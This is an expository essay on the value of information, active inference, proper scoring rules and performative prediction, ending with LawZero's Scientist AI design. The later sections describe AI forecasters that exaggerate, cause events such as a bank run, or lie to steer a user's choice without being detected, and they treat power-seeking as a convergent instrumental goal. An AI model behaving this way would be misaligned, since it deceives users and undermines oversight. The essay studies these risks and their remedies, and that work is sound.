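An agent may also refuse free evidence because it expects to misuse it. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that agents have good reason to be uncertain about how they will update, and that this uncertainty can make it irrational to accept free and relevant information. Suppose the pump agent knows that it will forget how rare faults are, so that an alarm will raise its credence in a fault to 0.9 and silence will lower it only to 0.1. If a missed fault and a needless shutdown carry equal losses, the agent will shut the pump down at every alarm, for an average loss of 0.100 per period. Without the alarm, it would keep its prior of 0.02 and leave the pump running,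 for an average loss of 0.020. If the loss from a missed fault is 20, the agent's credence will stay above the threshold of 0.048 even when the alarm is silent. It will then never run the pump, and its average loss will be 0.98, compared with 0.40 without the alarm. In both cases, the agent should disconnect the alarm if it can't correct its own reasoning.

Information can leave an agent worse off if other people react to the agent having it. Suppose a contractor services the pump carefully because no alarm would catch a mistake. When the owner installs one, the contractor becomes careless, and faults rise from 2% of periods to 20%. If a missed fault costs 20, the owner's average loss per period rises from 0.40 to 0.48. The alarm would still be worth having if the owner could install it secretly.

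Philosophers find the exception for agents with imprecise credences most puzzling. These agents use a range of probabilities when they have too little evidence to settle on one. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that Good's theorem does not hold for them under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. One reason is dilation, in which a range of probabilities gets wider whatever the agent learns. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) describes a case where a credence of exactly 1/2 widens to the whole range from 0 to 1 whichever way a coin lands.

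A sealed envelope holds a card marked "heads" or "tails". The agent has no idea which, so it allows every probability from 0 to 1 for "heads". Someone then tosses a fair coin. Before seeing the result, the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the coin matching the card, because a fair coin has an even chance of matching either marking. If it sees heads, the coin matches only if the card is marked "heads", so the agent now allows every probability from 0 to 1 for a match. The same happens if it sees tails.

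Now suppose the agent can choose between a certain 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the coin matches. Before it looks at the coin, the bet is worth 0.5 to it, so it takes the bet. If it judges actions by their lowest expected utility, it will take the 0.4 after looking, whatever it sees. It can foresee this, so by its present standards it should pay up to 0.1 to avoid looking. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that, for the same set of probabilities, one updating rule may produce dilation and another may not. One can take the example as an argument against imprecise credences or against judging actions by their lowest expected utility, but an agent that combines the two can't rely on Good's theorem.

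### Exploring over many decisions

Evidence is worth more when the agent can use it repeatedly. Suppose the pump's condition will stay the same for several periods, the agent must decide in each period whether to run it, and only an inspection would reveal a fault during that time. If an inspection costs 1, it is worth its cost over two periods when a missed fault causes a loss of 20, and over seven when the losses are equal.

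An ideal Bayesian planner takes this into account automatically. Let b be its current credences, r(b, a) the expected immediate utility of an action, and b_o its credences after observing o. The best total it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b_o) ]

Each V(b_o) includes a later choice, which the planner will make using what it has learned by then. An inspection's value therefore comes entirely from the later decisions it improves, so a separate reward for curiosity could only distort the calculation.

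Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, measures the value of information in such problems by comparing the ideal planner with one that plans as if it will never update its beliefs. The second planner would never pay for an inspection, because it expects to do the same thing afterwards. Another shortcut, Q-MDP, assumes that the agent will know the state for certain after its next step. A planner that uses it won't pay for an inspection either, because it expects to learn the state without one.

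Engineers use such shortcuts because ideal planning soon becomes impossible. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, the planner must consider more than a million histories after ten steps. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions likely to teach the agent something. The bonus may reward surprise, information gain, or visits to unfamiliar states. Rewarding surprise is risky because a fair coin keeps surprising the agent for as long as it watches, even if the tosses don't help it predict anything and so provide no information gain.

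Information gain is a poor substitute for the value of information. Suppose an inspection costs 0.3 and a naive planner gets a fixed bonus for each bit it expects to learn. The bonus is the same whether a missed fault costs 20 or 1, so the agent inspects in both cases or in neither, although it should inspect only when a missed fault costs 20. The bonus would have to be 1.36 per bit in the first case and 0.25 in the second to match the inspection's value. Wei describes an older method that switches between pursuing the goal and reducing uncertainty, depending on the entropy of the agent's current belief. This method would have the same problem, since that entropy is 0.62 bits in both cases.

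Some agents will not learn even when evidence would be easy to get. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, convinced that the sun will not rise without it. The sun always rises, so the tribe never sees evidence against its belief. An agent that wrongly thinks its pump is usually faulty could likewise keep its false belief if it always shuts the pump down and nobody checks afterwards. An information bonus helps only an agent that has some doubt. The tribe is certain what would happen if it skipped the ritual, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping it.

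### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts by minimizing quantities called free energies. Its supporters say it makes agents explore without an added exploration bonus. The agent has a preference distribution p̃(o) instead of a utility function, and this distribution gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. A designer who starts with losses can set p̃(o) proportional to exp(−λ × loss). This is a case of exponential tilting, and a higher λ makes the preferences more sharply peaked.

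The agent scores each action by its expected free energy, and lower is better:

G(a) = E[ log q(s|a) − log p̃(o, s) ]

Here q(s|a) is the agent's honest prediction of the state if it takes the action, and E is an average over the states and observations it predicts. The usual choice for p̃(o, s) is p̃(o) × q(s|o, a), which is biased about what the agent will observe but honest about what each observation would indicate. Putting this into the formula gives

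G(a) = E[ log q(s|a) − log p̃(o) − log q(s|o, a) ]

= −E[ log p̃(o) ] − E[ log ( q(s|o, a) / q(s|a) ) ]

The first average, E[log p̃(o)], is the practical term, which is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The other is the KL divergence of the agent's updated beliefs from its current ones, averaged over what it might observe. This equals the information gain, so an agent that minimizes G seeks both preferred observations and informative ones.

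*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) rewrites G as the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations given the state, so it is high for an unreliable sensor.

The pump example shows how the two terms trade off. Standard active inference compares fixed sequences of actions, such as "inspect, then shut down" and "wait, then shut down". Both sequences end with the same step, which cancels out. If the agent has no preference between the inspection results, the remaining difference is the information gain from the inspection minus λ times its price. The information gain is 0.62 bits, or 0.43 nats, so the agent buys the inspection if it costs less than 0.43/λ.

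| λ | Highest price the agent will pay | Correct price if a missed fault costs 20 | Correct price if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.32 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 0.51 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 2.78 | 0.155 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.845 | 0.155 |

The loss from a missed fault does not affect how much the agent will pay to learn. A designer could get the right price by setting λ to 0.51 or 2.78, depending on the losses, but would first have to work out the value of information. Multiplying every loss by ten changes no decision in expected utility theory, but here it has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. The agent will then pay only a tenth as much, on the original scale of losses, for the same information.

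Sophisticated inference, a recursive version of the theory, lets the agent plan what to do after each possible observation. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that in the limit of very high λ, the standard version maximizes reward only one step ahead, while the recursive version does so over any finite number of steps. But the recursive version adds information gain to a practical term that already includes the full value of the inspection. With λ at 1, and if nothing else will reveal the pump's condition, the agent would pay up to 1.28 for the inspection when a missed fault costs 20, and up to 0.59 when the losses are equal. Wei shows that information gain has a weight of 1/λ relative to reward, and warns that when λ is low the agent may be "distracted" from its task.

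### What different preferences do to an agent

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tested how the choice of preference distribution affects behaviour. Agents had to cross a grid of nine tiles from one corner to the opposite one, without knowing at first where each move would lead. Only 6 of the 256 possible sequences of four moves reached the goal. Agents with hard preferences put nearly all the probability on a single tile, while agents with soft preferences also gave some to nearby tiles. Some agents had shaped preferences, with a different intermediate target for each step. Ten agents of each type made 200 attempts each.

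All the agents with hard, shaped preferences succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onward. Those with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn and occasionally failed later on. Among agents without shaping, the share that succeeded fell sharply at around the fiftieth attempt, then recovered to at least 60% on most attempts. Within this group, agents with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones. The agents without shaping also found all six routes, while those with shaped preferences kept to one and learned less about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this wider knowledge might help if something blocked a route, though they did not test this.

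They also found that agents without shaping sometimes gave better scores to unfamiliar sequences that failed than to sequences that worked. Suppose an agent's preference distribution puts 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight tiles. A sequence that the agent is certain will end on a particular wrong tile has a risk of log(1/0.01), or 4.61. A sequence that it thinks is equally likely to end on any of the nine tiles has a risk of 1.91. The one-in-nine chance of reaching the goal accounts for 0.50 of the difference. The other 2.20 is the entropy of the agent's prediction, so most of the reduction in risk comes from the agent not knowing where it will end up. Trying such a sequence teaches the agent something, so risk can encourage exploration too, even though it is supposed to be the practical part of the formula.

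Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, found that preferences had an even greater effect. In one task, an agent had to choose between two goals, only one of which gave a reward. A cue at the end of a dead-end corridor revealed which one. An agent minimizing expected free energy never visited the cue in 200 trials and reached the rewarded goal in 45% of them. When Kouw encoded its preferences in a form that made a wrong guess worse than waiting, the same kind of agent visited the cue every time and failed only once.

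The difference comes from the original preferences, which assigned a probability of 0.998 to a reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to no result yet. Each step without a reward was therefore worse by log(0.998/0.001), or 6.9, than a step with one. The information gained by learning which of two equally likely goals is the right one is at most 0.69, too little to justify a detour.

### Setting the weight on curiosity

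Kouw's solution is to require a minimum amount of information, equal to the entropy of the preference distribution, and calculate the weight on information gain that achieves it. If the agent would gather that much anyway, the weight is zero. Otherwise, the weight rises until the agent expects to reach the minimum. A weight of 1 gives ordinary expected free energy. Kouw's agent visited the cue in every trial and reached the right goal in 84% of them, compared with 37% for Q-MDP. But no plan could supply the required information in this task, so the weight rose to the highest value Kouw allowed, 1,000. In the trials it failed, the agent dithered in the corridor after seeing the cue. When Kouw varied the minimum, the agent went from guessing blindly to always visiting the cue, so the designer still controls the agent's curiosity by choosing the minimum.

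Another of Kouw's tasks shows how too much curiosity can hurt performance. The agent could visit a cue that revealed the right goal or test a gate to learn where it led, but it didn't have time for both in one trial. It tested the gate in each of the first 29 trials and chose the right goal in only 34% of them. After that it went to the cue and was always right. An agent using ordinary expected free energy, which gave information less weight, last tested the gate in trial 15. An agent that knew from the start where the gate led never used it and was right in every trial, so what the others learned from testing it didn't help them get the reward.

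Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, make the weight an explicit choice. Their method is for problems where every measurement is expensive, such as testing chemicals or tracking a pollution plume. It chooses the next measurement x, with outcome y, to maximize

β × I(s; (x, y)) − E[h(y)]

Here I is the information gain about a quantity s that the designer selects, and h is the regret, or how far the outcome falls short of what the designer wants. This follows from expected free energy when the preference distribution is proportional to exp(−h/β), so β corresponds to 1/λ. Different choices of s and h reproduce several standard methods, exactly or approximately. Without the regret term, for example, the method becomes pure experimental design, which aims only to learn.

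Li and colleagues report that the method reduced the risk of bad decisions in environmental monitoring by up to 39% compared with a greedy method. In a search for drugs, it found an average of 9.75 new families of active molecules, compared with 2.00 for greedy search. They also used it to design vehicles for safety and to allocate energy while it was still learning its users' preferences. These results are good evidence that an agent with some curiosity can outperform one with none, but weaker evidence for expected free energy as a theory, because the method lets β change as the agent learns.

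Choosing s well can prevent some distractions. If all faults have the same consequences, s should only distinguish a faulty pump from a sound one, so that the agent isn't rewarded for finding out which part has failed. But only β can reflect how large the losses are. Whether the loss from a missed fault is 20 or 1, the best action depends on whether the pump is faulty, so s is the same and the inspection still yields 0.62 bits.

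### Whether the balance is principled

Supporters of active inference argue that expected free energy measures reward and information in the same units, and that curiosity follows from the more basic principle of minimizing free energy. They reason that an agent that always minimizes free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore choose actions with low expected free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that this argument has a gap. An agent interpreting an observation it already has minimizes variational free energy, which rewards beliefs that explain the observation and penalizes moving far from the prior. The natural extension of this quantity to future observations is what they call the free energy of the future:

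F(a) = E[ log q(s|o, a) − log p̃(o, s) ]

It differs from G(a) only in the first logarithm, which contains the agent's updated beliefs instead of its current ones. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

F(a) − G(a) = E[ log ( q(s|o, a) / q(s|a) ) ]

The right side is the information gain, so expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is there "by construction". They also argue that an agent minimizing F would explore as little as possible, but that depends on how one specifies the preferences. With p̃(o, s) as defined above, F reduces to −E[log p̃(o)], which neither rewards nor penalizes learning. In both cases, extending free energy into the future gives the agent no reason to seek information.

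Millidge and colleagues propose minimizing the KL divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective has a simpler justification and includes the same information gain, but it can lead to strange goals because the agent does best when the two futures match exactly. If the desired future assigns pump damage a probability of 0.01, the agent scores best when damage happens in 1% of periods rather than never. Expected free energy has the same defect when the agent can observe the state directly, because ambiguity is then zero and only the divergence is left.

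Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, answer the criticism by recovering expected free energy from ordinary variational free energy. They add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which make informative plans more probable. The theorem in a 2025 paper with the same title requires these priors to have a particular form. The result shows that one kind of inference can handle both perception and planning, which may be useful to engineers. It doesn't explain why an agent should want information, because the priors already contain that assumption. Kouw objects on similar grounds that the desired results of inference should not count as prior knowledge.

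Wei's defence seems stronger because it does not depend on where the formula came from. The standard agent plans as if it will never update its beliefs, so it overlooks the benefits of learning, and information gain partly makes up for this. Wei derives an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with an ideal planner, and including information gain lowers that limit. But a lower limit does not guarantee a smaller loss, and the proof assumes that the information gain, measured in natural logarithms, is always at least 2. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the pump is faulty, can yield at most 0.69. Wei also assumes that the designer has scaled the preferences so that reward outweighs information gain.

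On this account, expected free energy is an exploration bonus with a default weight. It may work well where ideal planning is impossible, but the weight is right only if the preferences happen to have the right scale.

### Whether almost any agent wants information

Good's theorem holds for every utility function, so it appears to apply even to agents whose goals are unknown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, discusses the broader idea of a convergent instrumental goal, something useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. Researchers worried about advanced AI have proposed several, including self-preservation, resources and information. Tarsney treats information as a form of power because it helps an agent get what it wants, whatever that is.

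The prediction is weaker than it looks, because the theorem shows only that free evidence is not harmful. Such evidence can still have no value, as with the pump's original alarm for an agent with equal losses. The theorem also doesn't establish how much an agent will give up for information, and it doesn't apply to an agent with a final goal of remaining ignorant, such as a person who avoids hearing how a film ends.

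Tarsney also proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For an example involving information, suppose the agent can consult one of two sensors after the pump's alarm sounds. The sensitive sensor detects every fault but also goes off in 30% of fault-free pumps. The strict sensor never goes off in a fault-free pump but misses 30% of faults.

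If the loss from a missed fault is 20, the sensitive sensor is worth 0.59, because the pump is certain to be safe when that sensor stays silent. The strict sensor is worth nothing, because even when it stays silent, the credence in a fault is 0.052, just above the threshold for shutting the pump down, so the agent shuts it down either way. If the losses are equal, the strict sensor is worth 0.11 and the sensitive one is worth nothing, because even when the sensitive sensor goes off, the credence in a fault is only 0.38 and the agent keeps the pump running. An observer who knew only that the agent wanted information could not predict which sensor it would choose.

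Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Complete information similarly makes agents' choices easier to predict. Both agents would prefer the engineer's inspection to either sensor, because it reveals everything the sensors could and leaves no errors, so the losses from errors don't affect the choice.

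## Agents that value accuracy for its own sake

Tarsney's agents want information because it helps them get something else. An agent could also want accurate beliefs for their own sake, as people do when they wonder how old the universe is. Anyone who builds or judges such an agent needs a way to score its beliefs, and a poorly chosen scoring rule can reward the agent for reporting something it doesn't believe.

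### Scores that reward honest reports

Suppose the pump's alarm has sounded, so the agent's credence in a fault is 0.155. Its owner asks for a probability and will penalize the agent by the distance between its report and the truth, which is 1 if the pump has a fault and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that reports r has an expected penalty of 0.155 × (1 − r) + 0.845 × r, which equals 0.155 + 0.69r. This is lowest when r is 0, so the agent should report that a fault is impossible.

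Squaring the distance removes this incentive. The result is the Brier loss, and an agent with credence p that reports r expects to pay

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only (r − p)², which is zero when r equals p. The pump agent expects a loss of 0.131 if it reports 0.155, and 0.534 if it reports 0.79, the figure from the classifier trained on thinned data. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls p(1 − p) the entropy. It measures how hard the event is to predict, and even an honest agent expects to lose that much.

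A scoring rule is proper if no report does better in expectation than the agent's true credence, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, is strictly proper, like the Brier score. Misreporting p as r lowers the expected logarithmic score by the KL divergence of p from r. The pump agent expects a score of −0.43 if it reports honestly and −1.36 if it reports 0.79. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers use the negative of this score as a loss when they train language models. Certainty in a falsehood gets a Brier loss of 1 but a logarithmic score of negative infinity.

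For every strictly proper rule, let G(p) be the score an agent with credence p expects if it reports honestly. G is a curve that bends upward. If the agent reports r instead, its expected score is the height at p of the straight line touching the curve at r. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so misreporting always lowers the expected score. For the Brier rule, G(p) is −p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0.5, so an honest agent expects better scores on events it considers nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. This is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the events.

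### From accuracy to the laws of probability

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce used measures of accuracy to argue, without appealing to bets, that rational credences obey the laws of probability. A person with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation has a total Brier loss of 0.1525 if the proposition is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Lowering both credences by 0.025 makes them add up to 1 and reduces the loss by 0.00125 in either case. Joyce proved that, for a broad class of measures, whenever credences break the laws, other credences that obey them are more accurate however things turn out, so someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to keep the original ones.

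The argument depends on which measures of error are allowed. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and a detective gives each a credence of 1/3. If error is the plain distance between each credence and the truth (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent), the detective's total error is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3. A detective with a credence of 0 in every suspect's guilt would have a total error of only 1, whoever did it. Joyce's conditions exclude this measure, and critics have asked whether there is any reason to accept the conditions apart from the conclusion they lead to. One answer is that, under an acceptable measure, an agent with perfectly good probabilities should not expect to reduce its error by abandoning them without new evidence, as the first detective would under plain distance.

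Philosophers now call this approach epistemic utility theory, because it treats accuracy as a kind of utility. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended it to learning in *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006). Suppose an agent must decide in advance which credences q_e to adopt after each possible observation e. If S(q, s) is the score of credences q in state s, the plan has an expected score of

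Σ P(e) × [ Σ P(s|e) × S(q_e, s) ]

The expression in square brackets is the score that someone with credences P(s|e) would expect from reporting q_e. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, this expected score is highest when q_e equals P(s|e), so the best plan is to follow Bayes' rule.

Before the pump agent knows whether the alarm will sound, it expects a Brier loss of 0.0172 if it plans to follow Bayes' rule and 0.0196 if it plans to ignore the alarm. It expects a loss of 0.0900 if it plans to disregard how rare faults are and set its probability of a fault to 0.9 if the alarm sounds and 0.1 if it doesn't.

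### Buying truths with a falsehood

Both arguments assume that the agent's credences don't affect what is true. Greaves dropped this assumption in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In one of the paper's cases, Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and all of them can read her mind. Each will come out to play with probability 1 − q/2, where q is Emily's credence that a child is in front of her.

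If Emily believes her eyes, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is give each a credence of 1/2, for a total Brier loss of 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten are certain to come out, and she can be certain of it too. Her only loss is then 1, for the single false belief. In general her loss is

(1 − q)² + 10 × (q/2) × (1 − q/2)

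which rises steadily from 1 when q is 0 to 2.5 when q is 1. With only four children in the summerhouse, every value of q gives a loss of 1, and with fewer than four she does best to believe the truth. The logarithmic score makes complete certainty in a falsehood too expensive, but it doesn't prevent the trade. With ten children, Emily's best credence is then about 0.06, for a total loss of 4.2 instead of 6.9.

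Most people think Emily would be irrational to doubt what she can see. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013), Selim Berker argues that such trade-offs discredit the idea that beliefs are justified by how well they promote accuracy. In one case Berker discusses, which involves no mind-reading, an atheist scientist wants a grant from a religious foundation that funds only believers and would see through a pretence. The grant would pay for research leading to many true beliefs, but this is no evidence that God exists. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it sacrifices one person for others as if they were parts of a single being. Berker similarly objects that a belief's justification depends on the proposition believed, and that gains in accuracy about other propositions cannot make up for a lack of evidence for that one.

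Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019) that valuing accuracy, properly understood, does not justify the trade. Actions should be judged by their effects, but beliefs should be judged by how well they fit the world, with the world held fixed. Suppose Emily is certain there is a child in front of her and gives each of the other ten a credence of 1/2 of coming. By her own credences, the rival set of beliefs, on which there is no child here and all ten are coming, has an expected loss of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, while her own has an expected loss of 2.5. The rival looks better only if she counts the children that adopting it would bring out, but then she is evaluating the act of deceiving herself rather than the beliefs.

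Richard Pettigrew takes the opposite view in *Making Things Right* (2018), accepting that an agent should depart from the evidence when doing so makes its beliefs more accurate overall. He argues that people have learned to condemn every such departure because following the evidence is almost always the best way to be accurate. Their intuitions are therefore a poor guide to the rare cases where departing from it improves accuracy.

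Konek and Levinstein have the better account of belief, since nothing the imps do makes it less obvious that there is a child on the grass. But accuracy can be a standard for an agent's beliefs without being a goal of its actions, and their account doesn't show that an agent with accuracy as its goal would refuse the trade. If such an agent can edit its own memory, adopting a belief is one of its actions, and it will judge that action by its effects.

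Even as a standard for beliefs, accuracy sometimes does not determine which credence to have. In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If that credence is p, his expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is zero whether he is certain he will succeed or certain he will fail. An agent that cared only about accuracy would be indifferent between the two.

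### Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasters can have Bob's kind of influence by publishing a forecast. Suppose that announcing a probability of 0.95 makes an event 95% likely, and announcing 0.5 leaves it at 50%. Both announcements are accurate, but the expected Brier loss is 0.0475 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A forecaster that minimizes this loss will announce 0.95, even if the event is a disaster.

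Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals on its own and shapes the information people rely on. Such an agent could make its own predictions easier by shaping that information.

The formula for accuracy can also represent a preference about the world. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model parts of a neural network as agents. Each has a probability distribution P and gets utility log P(o) from outcome o, because training raises this quantity. log P(o) measures accuracy when the outcome is fixed and P can vary, but when P is fixed and the outcome can vary, it represents a preference for outcomes the agent expects. An agent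 that gives one of two outcomes a probability of 0.9 expects a score of −0.33 by its own beliefs, but would get −0.11 if something made that outcome certain.

Emily needed several propositions to make a false belief pay. Oesterheld and colleagues show that one is enough. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and customers read the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability of p, the actual probability becomes

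f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Announcements of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are fixed points, meaning they remain accurate after customers react. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer 0.1, the announcement that keeps the bank safe. Its expected loss is lowest, at 0.054, when it exaggerates by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to 0.946.

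A predictor with much less influence can also lower its expected loss by exaggerating. Suppose 0.8 is the only fixed point, and raising the announcement by 10 percentage points raises the event's probability by 2 points. The best report under the Brier rule is 0.90. The event's probability is then 0.82, so the report is off by 0.08, but the event is more predictable and the expected loss is 0.154, compared with 0.160 for reporting 0.8.

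Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes a fixed point the best report, even when there is exactly one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best report is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the predictor's influence can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But such a rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, like paying a forecaster millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

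Another remedy is to have the predictor search differently, by treating the event's probability as fixed by its last announcement, finding the best report for that probability, and repeating. Any announcement it settles on is a fixed point. This method applies Konek and Levinstein's distinction to training, because it scores each prediction against the world as it is and ignores how the prediction would change it. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 0.55 will drift down to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.65 will drift up to 0.9. Neither predictor is trying to cause a run, but its starting point determines whether one is likely.

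### Changing what the forecaster gains

A forecaster can also predict what will happen under each possible response to a forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents those cases. There may be no single forecast that would be right, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

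This creates a new incentive to manipulate the choice of response. Suppose a user will take whichever of two actions has the higher predicted chance of success, and the true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, because the user takes the better action, which succeeds half the time. If the forecaster says 0.2 for the better action, the user takes the worse one and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the user never tries the better action. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules cannot prevent such manipulation in general.

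They offer two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the user does, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to affect which action the forecaster wants the user to take. This requires someone to write down the user's utility function. The other is to penalize the forecaster only for (r − p)² and not for the entropy. Both announcements in the example, 0.95 and 0.5, then have a loss of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event predictable. But p has to be estimated from several outcomes of the same action under the same forecast, which is impossible for an event that happens only once.

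Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, has two or more forecasters compete, each receiving its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the world more predictable raises every forecaster's own score equally, so none of them gains from it. Hudson proves that a user who acts on the most favourable prediction for each action ends up choosing the best action. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover forecasters that share a mistake. In toy experiments, models trained to compete did not learn to manipulate the choice, and competition removed manipulation that models had learned earlier.

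### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All these solutions try to ensure that a predictor pursuing a high score gets one by being honest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors want to avoid building such a predictor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, is developing the idea. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as depending on intelligence, goals and the means to act. They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

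An agent that wants its predictions to be accurate may change events to match them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. But training may also produce a system that predicts accurately without valuing accuracy, and such a system would not have this reason to influence the outcome.

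*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training is meant to produce such a system. Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, and so may learn to imitate the goals people express in it. The Scientist AI would instead learn from data that labels direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as something someone said. A claim by the Flat Earth Society, for example, enters the data as a fact about what the society said, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

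Training then moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior given this fixed set of records. Developers must not reward a version of the predictor for what happens after its answers are released, or choose between saved versions based on their accuracy in use. They can use later events only by adding them to the dataset for a new training run. Under these rules, a predictor that gives an event a probability of 0.95 and then makes it happen gets no credit, because the records it trains on do not change.

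A predictor that ignored its own influence would often be wrong, since people act on predictions. Critics raised this objection to the 2025 proposal to ask only about worlds the system could not affect. The 2026 design treats each released prediction as an intervention whose effects the predictor can forecast. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for an answer that stays accurate once it is released. If there are several, it can choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the bank, the predictor would estimate the chance of a run after each possible announcement, and the scaffold would announce a probability of 0.1.

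*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that asking a predictor to choose the better of several valid predictions brings back the problem of giving it the right values. The scaffold doesn't solve that problem, but it applies the separation principle by keeping those values in code that people can inspect and out of the predictor's beliefs.

The scaffold also has a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that many individually acceptable releases will not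 add up to a serious risk.

### Whether goals could appear anyway

The most fundamental objection is that accurate prediction may itself produce goals. One reply to *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is that developers fit predictors to past data, so a predictor has no reason to influence the future. The counterargument is that the model that fits the data best may well be one that reasons about how to achieve goals, because such reasoning works in so many situations. A LessWrong comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a system good at forming hypotheses will probably form some about itself.

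Bengio and colleagues answer with a theorem. They call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit even behind the guardrail. Group all the predictors that could exist before training by how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

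They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might harm 100 users only if the guardrail missed 100 warning signs for each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They also argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm.

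The theorem follows in a few lines once one assumes that C exists, so the dispute is about the sizes of C and R. The paper's figure of 10^−20,000 is only an illustration. It assumes that mistakes are independent, which is unrealistic for a neural network, because a single tendency to underrate slow psychological harm could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. Nobody can calculate C or R directly, and the paper acknowledges that experiments could show that R is large but could not alone establish that it is small.

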